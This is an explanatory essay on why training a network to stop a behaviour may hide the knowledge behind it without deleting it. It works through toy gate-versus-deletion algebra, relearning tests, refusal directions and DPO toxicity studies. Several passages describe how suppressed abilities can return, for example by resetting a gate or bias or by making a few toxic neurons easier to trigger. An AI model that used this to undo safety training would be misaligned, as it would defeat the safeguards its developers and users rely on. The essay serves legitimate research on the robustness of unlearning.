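# Why a single inhibitory gate can be cheaper for gradient descent than deleting distributed knowledge

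## What it means to hide or to delete what a network knows

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, billions of them in a modern language model. Developers set these numbers by training, an automatic procedure that runs the network on examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs come out right. Sometimes the trained model does something they don't want, such as reproducing private addresses from its training text or explaining how to culture a dangerous pathogen. A common remedy is more training aimed at the unwanted behaviour. This usually stops the behaviour, but there is good evidence that much of the knowledge behind it often remains in the network.

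One explanation is that training hides knowledge because hiding it is a smaller job than deleting it. On this view, the knowledge is spread across many of the network's weights, while a single internal signal could block all of it at once. Whether that is right depends on how training changes the weights and on what "smaller" means.

### One training step

Most of the adjustable numbers are *weights*, each of which sets the strength of one connection between two units. A unit multiplies the value of each unit in the layer before it by the weight on the connection between them, adds up the products and a constant of its own (its *bias*), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's *activation*. One common choice of function, the ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights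 stay the same.

Training also needs a number for how wrong the output is. This is the *loss*, and it is low when the output matches the example. For each weight, the *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight goes up, and a step of gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. Training consists of a great many such steps.

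*How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, derives the gradient on any one weight as the product of the activation coming in through the weight and the error signal at the unit it feeds. The error signal is the rate at which the loss changes as that unit's summed input changes. With an incoming activation of 0.5 and an error signal of 0.2, the gradient is 0.1, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the weight drops by 0.001. If either factor is zero, the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change, however bad the output is.

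Both kinds of zero occur. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, not Deleted*, built a network with sixteen inputs, small enough to follow each input's contribution. When they set one input to zero in every example, the weights leading out of it had a gradient of exactly zero and did not change over 5,000 training steps, while the rest of the network kept learning.

The error signal can vanish as well. Training computes this signal backwards, from output to input, multiplying at each stage by the connecting weights and by the slope of each unit's function. A ReLU's slope is zero when its summed input is negative, so no error signal passes through that unit to the weights behind it.

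### Features, and where the facts sit

Researchers usually study a network through the activations of a whole layer rather than through individual weights. They treat these activations, often thousands of numbers, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They then look for *features*, which are properties of the input or of the upcoming output that the network represents internally. They usually assume that each feature has its own *direction*, a line in the space. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) writes a layer's activation as the sum of each feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A feature can be read from the layer with a weighted sum of the activations, which every unit in the next layer already computes. A network that has a direction for some property can therefore act on that property with very little extra computation.

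*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the standard examples of features represented as directions. In some early language models, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as that from "man" to "woman". In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it shifted the model's text towards the bridge. But some features have no single direction (days of the week lie on a circle in the models that researchers examined), and the accuracy of a linear readout can depend heavily on which property it looks for. In a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, a linear readout was right 62 to 75 percent of the time when it classified the piece on a square as black or white, but reached 99 percent when it classified the piece as "mine" or "yours".

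Facts are harder to locate. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that recalling one fact takes several steps, in layers that need not be adjacent, and that more than one route through the network yields the same answer. The search covered only some combinations of layers, so there may well be more routes than it found. The experiments opened those routes by intervening on the network, and it is unclear whether the network uses them all when it runs normally. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that a model also uses different weights to recall the same fact in different tasks.

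*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. It locates single units in early layers that respond to one particular person or place, even when the name is misspelled or in another language. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other six models. A unit that responds to Paris looks more like a point of entry to the facts about Paris than a store of them, so both findings may be right. *Copies* of a fact are separate sets of weights that each contribute to it. They need not be identical, and nobody has a reliable count of them for a real model.

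### Telling suppression from deletion

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained network on a smaller, targeted dataset. *Unlearning* is fine-tuning meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. It usually starts from a *forget set* of examples of what the network should lose and a *retain set* of examples on which it should stay unchanged. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) splits the original training data into these two sets, which suits a request to erase somebody's records. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) instead uses curated examples of a wanted and an unwanted ability, which suits removing a dangerous skill that no single document taught.

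Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, give the most common recipe:

new weights = old weights − retain rate × retain gradient + forget rate × forget gradient

The first adjustment is ordinary gradient descent, which protects the retain set. The plus sign in front of the second turns descent into ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set and makes the network worse at it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes other methods that train the network to give a substitute reply such as "I don't know". Both approaches score only outputs, so any change to the weights that produces the right outputs meets the objective, whether or not the knowledge is still stored.

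A network can stop showing a behaviour through *suppression*, which leaves the weights that support it largely intact, or through *deletion*, which removes the supporting structure. The two can look the same from the network's output, and Samanta and colleagues warn against inferring deletion just because a behaviour has stopped. In their network, resetting a single bias restored part of the lost behaviour.

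A *relearning test* should distinguish suppression from deletion. The network is trained again on the lost material, and the tester measures how quickly the ability returns. After suppression, it should return quickly because the weights are still there and training only has to remove whatever blocks them. After deletion, it should return no faster than it would develop in a network that never had it.

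Checking that last clause requires a comparison network. Lee, Kim and Jo use three networks: one trained on everything, one trained only on the retain set, and the unlearned one, which should be indistinguishable from the second. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* calls a network trained without the unwanted material an *oracle*. Its tests use several learning rates and count the strongest recovery, because one badly chosen rate could make a suppressed ability look deleted. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) took small networks trained on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. They then counted the training steps until the dropped rules were back at nine tenths of their usual rate, and compared this with the same network trained from random weights. That baseline is easier to beat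 than an oracle, because a random network also lacks all the general skills.

Relearning time can be measured in several ways. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the simplest, which counts passes through the forget set until the old accuracy returns. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) add up the gap between the network's current error and its final error over the course of relearning. Suppose two networks have equally bad outputs before relearning, and both start with a gap of 1. If the gap halves at every step in one network and shrinks by 10% at every step in the other, the totals are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 for the first and 10 for the second.

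In this test, fast recovery is strong evidence that the supporting weights survived, but slow recovery is weaker evidence that they did not. Luo and colleagues found that the simplest of their dropped rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo the suppression. A badly damaged network may also recover slowly, which is why Xu and colleagues also record whether performance on the retain set collapsed. Shankar and colleagues add a level between suppression and true forgetting, which they call attenuation, where the internal traces are weaker but still present.

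### A running example, and three meanings of "cheap"

Suppose a network outputs the correct home address of any of *N* private people when asked, and its developers train it to stop. The network stores *k* copies of each address, and in the simplest version each copy is a single weight with the value 1. When asked about one person, the network adds up that person's *k* weights to get a score of *k*, and it outputs the address if the score is above zero.

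The network also has a feature for "this question asks for a private address", with strength 1 on all such questions and 0 on everything else. Another weight, which starts at 0, connects this feature to all the scores. When the feature is active, the network subtracts the weight's value from every score. This weight is a *gate*, a small part of the network whose value controls whether other stored abilities reach the output. Training on questions from the retain set doesn't change the weight, because the feature is 0 on those questions and the weight's gradient is therefore 0 too.

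With 25 people and 4 copies of each address, 100 weights hold addresses. Deleting the addresses means changing all 100 weights from 1 to 0. The gate can suppress every address by going from 0 to 4, which leaves those weights unchanged.

| Change | Weights changed | Norm of the change | Steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy goes from 1 to 0 | 100 | 10 | about 1,000 |
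| The gate alone goes from 0 to 4 | 1 | 4 | about 4,000 |

"Cheap" can mean that few weights change, and the gate changes one weight for every hundred that deletion changes. The count is less tidy in real models. Shankar and colleagues cite a finding that between 0.9 and 2.4 percent of a model's weights carry the whole effect of unlearning. That is a small share, but in a model with seven billion weights it amounts to between 63 and 168 million weights.

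"Cheaper" can also mean that the *norm of the weight change* is smaller. To get the norm, square the change in every weight, add up the squares and take the square root. Deleting the knowledge with a hundred changes of size 1 gives a norm of 10, and adding the gate with one change of size 4 gives a norm of 4, so the gate again requires the smaller change, but by a smaller margin. Squaring makes large individual changes count for more. If the gate had needed a change of 12 instead of 4, deletion would have had the smaller norm. Luo and colleagues divide this norm by the norm of the original weights, which gives the size of the change relative to those weights.

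Measured in training steps, raising the gate takes longer than deleting the copies under Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Adam rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly one learning rate per step, whatever the size of its gradient. The hundred copies all move at the same time and reach zero after about 1,000 steps, while the gate has to move four times as far. Under plain gradient descent the gate can be faster, because a larger gradient produces a larger move and the questions about all 25 people contribute to the gate's gradient. The table also treats the two changes as alternatives, but actual training would move all 101 weights together and could stop with the gate partly raised and the copies partly reduced.

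There are three competing accounts of what fine-tuning does to a network like this one. In the first, training produces a shared gate because that is the easiest change that stops the behaviour. In the second, many small changes across the weights suppress the behaviour, with no single gate among them. In the third, training weakens the copies, but the learning signal stops as soon as the outputs are acceptable, before the copies are fully deleted.

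## The view that one shared gate is the cheapest change

The shared-gate account resembles an argument reported in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks. The argument is that training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's existing abilities without removing them.

The wrapper idea describes an outcome. Explaining why training would arrive there takes four premises:

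1. The knowledge is spread out, so deleting it requires changes to many weights.
2. The forbidden prompts share a feature that the network can already read.
3. One connection from that feature can block the output for all of those prompts.
4. Gradient descent takes the cheaper route.

If all four are true, fine-tuning should produce a gate and leave the stored knowledge almost untouched.

### How well the premises hold up

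*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* estimates that recalling a fact requires, on average, about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, two openly available language models. Deleting a fact becomes hard when several parts of a model contribute to it side by side, so that the answer survives the loss of any one of them. If the layers instead work in sequence and each is necessary, damaging any one is enough to lose the fact. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) finds that several components each push the output towards the correct answer independently, and that their effects add up. Backup pathways, if the network can fall back on them, would make deletion harder still. So knowledge does seem to be spread out in a way that makes deletion hard, though how widely is unknown.

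Whether the forbidden prompts share a feature depends on what the developers want to remove. Questions about private addresses have an obvious common property. But suppose the developers have to remove facts about 25 people who asked for deletion and keep facts about thousands who didn't. Nothing about the 25 names sets them apart, so the network has no existing feature for "people who asked". Training would have to build that feature or 25 separate gates. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* found units that respond to a single person. These units could feed the separate gates, but each gate would then cover only the facts about one person.

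There is some direct evidence of a shared feature for dangerous requests. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied four open chat models, including OLMo-3, whose developers publish saved versions from before and after fine-tuning. In OLMo-3, the directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Fine-tuning rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and further training left them there. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its cosine with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained network was only 0.155, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. This roughly matches the shared-gate account, in which fine-tuning attaches a new control to a network that can already recognise harm.

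Reblitz-Richardson then used 42 pairs of matched requests to test what the refusal decision in OLMo-3 depends on. Refusal responded to a single direction for harm, and adding broader moral content made little further difference, although the model's moral judgments did draw on that content. This supports the idea of one readable feature, but the harm direction is only part of the input, since about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. The result also may not hold for other models. Refusal in Llama seemed to depend on broad moral content, and the test on Qwen was too small to be conclusive.

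A single bias can act as a gate that hides a feature in a small network. When Samanta and colleagues reset one bias in their sixteen-input network, its ability to detect the suppressed input rose from 0.505 to 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they had frozen the weights leading into the hidden layer, so training could only suppress the input at the output stage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training would produce such a gate if those weights were also free to change.

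The remaining claim, about gradient descent, is the least obvious of the four. Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately, without comparing a gate with deletion, so whether it makes the smaller change depends on how those adjustments add up.

### A gate and its rivals in one equation

The calculation that follows is an illustration made up for this argument, not a published result. It generalises the network with 25 people and 4 copies of each address. There are *N* facts to suppress, and the network gives each of them the score

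Z = k·a·x − b·h

Each fact is stored in *k* copies of strength *a*, and each copy receives input *x* when someone asks about that fact. The shared feature has strength *h* on every forbidden question, and the gate weight *b* starts at 0. To keep the algebra short, *k*, *a* and *x* are the same for every fact, but each fact has its own copies. Training has to bring every score to zero.

Consider first what each route would cost alone. Deletion takes *N·k* weights from *a* to 0, so the norm of the change is *a*·√(*N·k*). The gate has to cancel the whole signal, which means *b·h* = *k·a·x*, and so *b* must rise to *k·a·x/h*. Dividing the first norm by the second gives

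deletion ÷ gate = √(N/k) · h/x

With 25 people, 4 copies and equal inputs, the ratio is √(25/4) = 2.5, which matches the ratio of the norms in the earlier table, 10 to 4.

Adding more facts increases the norm of deletion but not that of the gate, since one gate covers them all. Adding more copies of each fact favours deletion, because doubling the number of copies, *k*, doubles the signal that the gate must cancel but raises the norm of deletion only by a factor of √2. Measured by the norm, the gate's advantage in this model therefore comes from many facts sharing it, and storing more copies of each fact weakens that advantage. This contradicts the usual intuition that redundancy favours a gate by protecting knowledge from deletion.

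Now let plain gradient descent change everything at once. Take the loss to be half the sum of the squared scores. The error signal at each score is then simply Z. With an incoming activation of *x*, each copy has a gradient of *x·Z*, and one step lowers the copy by η·*x·Z*, where η is the learning rate. A fact has *k* copies, and each passes its change on to the score multiplied by *x*. The gate receives a gradient of −*h·Z* from every one of the *N* facts, so it rises by η·*N·h·Z*, and it passes that on multiplied by *h*. In a single step, therefore,

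drop in each score due to its copies = η · k·x² · Z

drop in each score due to the gate = η · N·h² · Z

Both drops contain the same factor η·Z, so the split between them stays constant until the scores reach zero. The gate's share of the work is

N·h² / (N·h² + k·x²)

With 10 copies and *h* = *x*, the share is 1,000/1,010, or 99 percent, for 1,000 facts and 1/11, or 9 percent, for a single fact. Averaging the loss over the facts instead of summing it would shrink both drops by the same factor and leave the share unchanged.

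If *R* is the norm of deletion divided by the norm of the gate, the gate's share is R²/(1 + R²). This is 50 percent when the norms are equal and 99 percent when deletion's norm is ten times the gate's. So the claim that gradient descent takes the route with the smaller norm is nearly right for plain gradient descent in this model. It uses both routes, but mostly the one with the smaller norm.

In the example with 25 people, *R* is 2.5 and the gate accounts for 86 percent of the reduction in each score. The gate ends at about 3.45, and each copy falls from 1 to about 0.86. The norm of this combined change is 3.71, slightly less than the 4 needed if only the gate changed, so even by the norm the smallest change is a mixture. It still counts as suppression, because setting the gate back to 0 would restore 86 percent of every score.

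### Sign descent reverses the result

The share above depends on the size of the gate's gradient, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which largely removes the effect of that size. Adam is hard to analyze by hand because each step depends on running averages of earlier gradients. A simpler rule, *sign descent*, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the learning rate in the opposite direction.

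Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* that setting Adam's averaging and a small stabilising constant to zero turns it into sign descent. In their experiments, sign descent with momentum (a running average that smooths the steps) closed most of the gap between plain gradient descent and Adam when each step used the whole training set. With small batches of examples, it could do worse than plain gradient descent.

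Later work shows more clearly what the simplification leaves out. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports on more than 1,300 language models, trained with careful tuning of each method. In models with 160 million weights, perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, was 53.6 for plain gradient descent with momentum, 23.2 for the signed version and 21.9 for Adam. The signed version closed 96 percent of the gap, but Adam reached the same quality with three quarters of the training. Sign descent is therefore a reasonable substitute for Adam in rough arithmetic. However, these experiments measured how well the methods reduce a loss, and two methods that reduce it equally well could still change different weights.

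Under sign descent with all *N* facts in every step, each copy falls by η and the gate rises by η. The copies lower a score by η·*k·x* per step, and the gate lowers it by η·*h*. The gate's share becomes

h / (h + k·x)

With 10 copies and equal inputs, this is 1/11, or 9 percent, whatever *N* is. The gate still has by far the largest gradient, because a thousand facts all push it in the same direction, but sign descent ignores gradient size. The fraction depends on how many weights on each side affect a given score, which here is ten copies and one gate.

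| Facts (*N*) | Copies of each (*k*) | Norm of deletion ÷ norm of gate | Gate's share, plain gradient descent | Gate's share, full-batch sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.32 | 9% | 9% |
| 25 | 4 | 2.5 | 86% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 99% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |

All rows assume *h* = *x*. In the second row, sign descent at a learning rate of 0.001 finishes in 800 steps, raising the gate to 0.8 and lowering every copy from 1 to 0.2, so the change is mostly deletion. The norm of the change is about 8, more than twice the 3.71 for plain gradient descent. Sign descent is still faster than raising the gate alone, which would take 4,000 steps.

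The two rules differ most in the third row, where the same network, trained on the same thousand facts, keeps 99 percent of the strength of its copies under one rule and 9 percent under the other. Anyone who argues that training will produce a gate because it is the cheapest change therefore has to say which measure of cost the optimiser follows.

Batch size matters too. Training rarely uses the whole forget set in each step. It goes through the set in smaller batches, and a copy has a gradient only when its own fact is in the batch, whereas the gate has one every time. If a pass through the forget set takes *P* batches, sign descent moves the gate *P* times in that pass and each copy once. The gate's share is then

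P·h / (P·h + k·x)

With 1,000 facts and 10 copies of each, the gate does half the work when each batch contains 100 facts, and 99 percent again when each contains one. Adam would probably leave more of the work to the copies than this formula does. It divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that weight's recent gradients. Most of a copy's recent gradients were zero, so its average is low and each appearance of the fact moves the copy by more than one learning rate. Small batches still restore much of the advantage that the gate loses under full-batch sign descent, and a large *N* matters again because it allows more batches per pass.

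Researchers can measure where the gradient for forgetting falls in real networks, which are not linear sums. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to forget one class of picture, such as all the ships. About 92 percent of the squared gradient fell in the last layers of the network. The toy calculation suggests that this happens because every picture of a ship uses the same few weights near the output, so the pictures' contributions to the gradient add up there, as they do at the gate.

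The same experiments also show that suppression near the output, though it may be the path of steepest descent, isn't the only way for training to hide a class. When Habbati and colleagues froze the last layers so that only earlier ones could change, training could still stop the network from naming the class. Wherever they allowed changes, a linear readout could still pick out the forgotten class from the network's internal activations. Blocking one class is also unusually easy in an image classifier because, unlike a language model, it has a separate output unit for each class.

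### Which questions the gate reaches

The calculation so far leaves out the questions that the network should still answer. The gate subtracts *b·h* from a score wherever the feature is active, so *h* has to be near zero on these questions, or the gate will damage the network's answers to them.

Suppose the gate alone suppresses the 25 addresses, so *b* = 4, and the feature has a strength of 0.1 on questions about the public addresses of companies. Each of those scores drops from 4 to 3.6. The network still gives the address because the score is above zero, but the margin is smaller, and a loss that penalises changes in behaviour on the retain set will rise. Training then has to weaken the gate or strengthen the permitted answers.

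The change needed to compensate grows with the number of permitted answers. If each has 4 copies of its own, every copy has to rise by 0.1. For *M* permitted answers, the norm of that repair is 0.1·√(4*M*), which reaches 10 when *M* is 2,500, as large a change as deleting all 25 private addresses. More generally, if the feature has a fraction *f* of its full strength on permitted questions, the repair is as large as deleting *N* answers once *M* = *N*/*f*². A general-purpose language model has far more answers to keep than to remove, so even a faint response of the feature to ordinary questions can cancel the gate's advantage. A feature for private addresses may be selective enough to avoid this, but one for "dangerous chemistry" has to stay inactive on a great deal of ordinary chemistry.

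The gate's selectivity has to come from the feature that opens and closes it, because the blocking mechanism itself doesn't seem to be selective. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) strengthened refusal inside three chat models regardless of what the prompt asked, and the models refused more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones.

The gate can also suppress too little. If an unusual phrasing activates the feature at half strength, a gate of 4 subtracts only 2, the score stays at 2, and the model outputs the address. Deleting the copies avoids this because the score is then zero however the question is worded. Training could correct the error by raising the gate to 8, but that would also double any harm to permitted questions.

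Deletion has side effects that the equation ignores. Each copy in the equation serves one fact, whereas real networks store many features in overlapping directions. Samanta and colleagues built networks in which two features lay in opposite directions along one line, then tried to remove one and keep the other. Removing the shared direction more than doubled the error on the feature they wanted to keep, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the output stage to suppress the unwanted feature left that error unchanged. They had forced the two features onto the same line, which is the worst case for deletion, and had frozen the weights that created this overlap. Even so, the result favours the gate, because it suggests that deletion can damage retained knowledge that training must then repair, and the simple norm of deletion doesn't include that repair.

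### One direction does not mean few weights

The best-known evidence that a single signal can control many of a language model's outputs comes from refusal. In 2024, researchers found that a single direction in the activations controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Joad and colleagues have since found several distinct refusal directions, but these behave much like one shared control.

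This is good evidence for a common control, because refusal covers requests about weapons, fraud, malware and much else, and a network could have learned a separate block for each. Reblitz-Richardson adds that the control sits at a narrow point. At the last position before the model begins its reply, the activations of all four models varied along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions, compared with more than 33 at ordinary word positions in three of them. Many different requests pass through that point, so it is a natural place for a gate.

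The finding is about activations, so it does not show that fine-tuning changed only a few weights.

The difference comes from how transformers, the usual design for language models, are built. A transformer keeps a running total of activations for each position in the text, and every layer reads the total and adds to it. Two parts of each layer do this. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part processes each position separately. Anything that later reads the total along the refusal direction receives only the sum. One component that adds 4 therefore gives the same reading as sixteen that each add 0.25, although training has built one strong connection in the first case and adjusted sixteen weak ones in the second.

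Many components seem to contribute to the refusal direction. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, describe the mechanism as sparse, yet it includes 28 to 48 percent of the components that could write to the direction, and their positions vary from model to model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studies a direction shared by refusing unsafe questions and declining questions the model can't answer. The attention heads (the parallel units inside attention) that contribute most to it are in late layers in a Llama and a Qwen model, but spread over a wide range of layers in a Gemma model.

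Even if many components write to a direction, fine-tuning may not have changed all of them. Some may have written to it before fine-tuning, and others may only pass on a signal from a single earlier layer. Changing one layer can alter what every later layer adds along that direction, even if the later layers' weights stay the same. Counting the components therefore doesn't show how many weights fine-tuning changed, which requires comparing the weights before and after.

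The toy equation gives a reason to expect many gate weights rather than one. Replace the single gate weight with *g* weights in different layers, each reading the shared feature at full strength and writing to the same total. These weights must add up to 4 to suppress the 25 addresses. With sixteen weights, each needs to rise to only 0.25, and the norm of the change is √(16 × 0.25²) = 1, compared with 4 for a single weight. In general, dividing the gate equally among *g* weights divides the norm of the change by √*g*.

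Spreading the gate over several layers increases its share under both training rules. Under plain gradient descent, the share becomes *g·N·h²*/(*g·N·h²* + *k·x²*), and sixteen gate weights raise it from 86 to 99 percent. Under full-batch sign descent, the share is *g·h*/(*g·h* + *k·x*), and it rises from 20 to 80 percent. The shared-gate account therefore avoids the worst result of the earlier calculation, but only if the gate is more than one connection. If training can put the same block in many places, doing so lowers the norm, and under a rule like sign descent the block may need to be in many places before its share exceeds half.

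Even a gate within one layer would usually involve many weights. A feature's direction can run across thousands of units, although the equation treats the feature as the activation of one unit. Connecting one such direction to another means adding a small amount to each weight between the units involved. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that can be nearly 17 million weights. The change responds to only one direction in the input and writes to only one in the output, which makes it the simplest case of a *low-rank update*, a change to a table of weights that acts along only a few directions. Such an update can have a small norm while changing almost every weight in the table. "One gate" could therefore mean one weight, one direction within a layer, or one signal that many layers help to produce. The refusal finding supports only the last of these, which is the weakest claim.

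Unlearning experiments also suggest that many parts of a network do the suppressing. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each neuron in a language model (here, a neuron is one number in a layer's activations) raised or lowered the probability of a fact, before and after unlearning. If training had deleted the facts, the influences that supported them should have shrunk. With most of the unlearning methods they tested, those influences shrank less than the opposing ones grew. This fits the claim that it is easier for training to add suppression than to remove knowledge. But the opposing influence came from many neurons across the network, and the result can be explained without a common signal behind them.

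## The view that suppression is spread over many small changes

The distributed account predicts that many neurons suppress the stored knowledge, with no common signal driving them. The knowledge survives, as it would with a single gate, but resetting any one weight would change almost nothing.

The most detailed evidence comes from training language models not to produce toxic text, meaning insults, slurs and obscenities.

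### How tiny shifts add up

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, worked with GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same text, one preferred and one not. Its loss is

loss = −log σ(β·log P − β·log N)

Here P is the new model's probability of the non-toxic continuation divided by the original model's, and N is the same ratio for the toxic continuation. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant the developer picks. The loss falls as P rises relative to N. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

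Lee and colleagues then looked for the weights that had produced the toxic text. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has one set of weights that reads the running total of activations and another that writes to it, and the neuron's activation scales what it writes. They trained a linear readout to separate toxic comments from harmless ones, which gave them a direction for toxicity, and selected the 128 neurons whose writing weights aligned most closely with it.

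DPO had barely changed those weights. Throughout the model, the old and new weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But the toxic neurons activated less. When the researchers made just seven of them much easier to trigger, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458, slightly above where it had started, so the change counts as suppression by the definitions used here.

The toxic neurons were less active because the running total had changed before it reached them and no longer matched their reading weights so well. Lee and colleagues call this change an offset. They traced it to small shifts in the writing weights of many neurons in earlier layers, most of which had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. These shifts could still produce the offset because GPT-2 uses GeLU rather than ReLU as its activation function. GeLU gives a small negative number when a neuron is inactive, as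 most neurons are on any given prompt, and multiplying a shift by a negative activation reverses its direction.

The rule for a single training step explains why so many neurons end up cooperating. Let *m* be a neuron's activation and *e* the error signal at the running total. All the layers add to the same total, so as a simplification *e* can be the same for every neuron. One step of gradient descent changes the neuron's writing weights by −η·*m·e*, where η is the learning rate. The neuron writes *m* times its weights, so what it adds to the total changes by

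m × (−η·m·e) = −η·m²·e

Since *m*² is positive whether *m* is positive or negative, every neuron pushes the total in the direction that lowers the loss, without any need for coordination between neurons.

Small shifts across many neurons can add up to a large offset. A toxic neuron in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium (counting from 0) has 19 layers before it, each with 4,096 feed-forward neurons, or 77,824 in all. Suppose, using invented values, that each of these neurons has an activation of −0.05 and its writing weights move by 0.001 against the offset. Each neuron then adds 0.00005 to the offset, and together they add 3.9, about as much as the single gate weight of 4 in the address example. But the norm of the whole change is only 0.001 × √77,824, or 0.28. Dividing a gate among sixteen weights reduced the norm for the same reason. The shifts have to agree in direction, because with random signs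 they would typically add up to only about 0.014.

The optimiser affects how evenly suppression is spread across neurons. Under plain gradient descent, a neuron's contribution is proportional to the square of its activation, *m*², so a neuron with an activation of −0.05 contributes 1/400 as much as one with an activation of 1. Sign descent changes both neurons' weights by the same amount, which raises the ratio to 1/20. Optimisers that even out step sizes therefore produce much more of the suppression through neurons that are barely active.

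Lee and colleagues explain the spread differently, conjecturing that DPO discourages large changes to any one weight because it derives from an objective that penalises outputs far from the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, and earlier experiments with it had found concentrated "wrappers" in late layers. The conjecture is plausible but untested. The penalty also applies to outputs, not weights, so a perfectly selective gate would incur no more of it than a spread-out change with the same effect. A gate would incur a larger penalty only if it also changed the model's outputs on text where they should stay the same.

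It isn't clear that the offset depends on the input, as a gate would. Lee and colleagues measured it on prompts that elicit toxic text, where it was fairly consistent across prompts. If it is equally strong on a recipe or a weather report, training has moved the model away from toxic text on every input.

### Why damping a few toxic neurons explains so little

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether the GPT-2 result could be explained by DPO quieting a few toxic neurons. They used GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of chosen neurons to their average values after DPO and measured how far toxicity fell. If quieting the toxic neurons were the whole mechanism, this should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

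It reproduced between 2.5 and 24 percent of the effect, even with the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction. With only the neurons that visibly promoted toxic words, the figure was as low as 0.4 percent. Gemma-2-2B had three such neurons.

Yang and colleagues then looked at every feed-forward neuron whose output had moved away from toxicity. They sorted these neurons into four groups by whether the writing weights pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. A neuron adds toxicity if its weights point towards toxicity and its activation is positive, or if its weights point away and its activation is negative. Neurons in the other two groups reduce toxicity. DPO weakened the neurons that had been adding toxicity and strengthened those that had been reducing it.

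The table converts the toxicity scores into percentages of DPO's full reduction. From the third column on, each column adds one more group to those before it.

| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | Pointing towards, positive | + pointing away, negative | + pointing towards, negative | + pointing away, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 41% | 98% | 105% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 3% | 12% | 41% | 85% |
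| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 7% | 62% | 74% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 2% | 63% | 85% | 117% |

The gain from one column to the next depends on the order in which the groups are added, so it doesn't measure the new group's own share. The fourth column is easier to interpret because it covers all the neurons that had been adding toxicity and were now adding less. Their changes were enough to produce nearly the whole effect in GPT-2 and more than 60 percent of it in Gemma and Mistral. In Llama, which ended up behaving much like the other three, they produced only 12 percent, and most of the reduction came from strengthening neurons that already worked against toxicity.

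The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four groups together contain more than half of all feed-forward neurons, and Yang and colleagues selected them for having moved in the right direction. A set chosen this way is almost bound to reproduce the effect. The remaining 42 to 48 percent of neurons had moved towards toxicity, and setting those alone to their values after DPO made all four models more toxic. DPO's overall effect was therefore the difference between two large sums of opposing changes. How far a neuron's activation moved was also almost uncorrelated with how toxic the neuron was, so much of the movement looks like drift.

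Another experiment is better evidence for the distributed account. Yang and colleagues left the weights unchanged and adjusted the activations of about 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, down for neurons pointing towards toxicity and up for those pointing away (with the signs reversed where the activation was negative). All four models became at least as non-toxic as DPO had made them, though they lost some accuracy in continuing Wikipedia sentences. So many small changes can suppress toxicity without a gate, but the experiment doesn't show whether DPO works that way.

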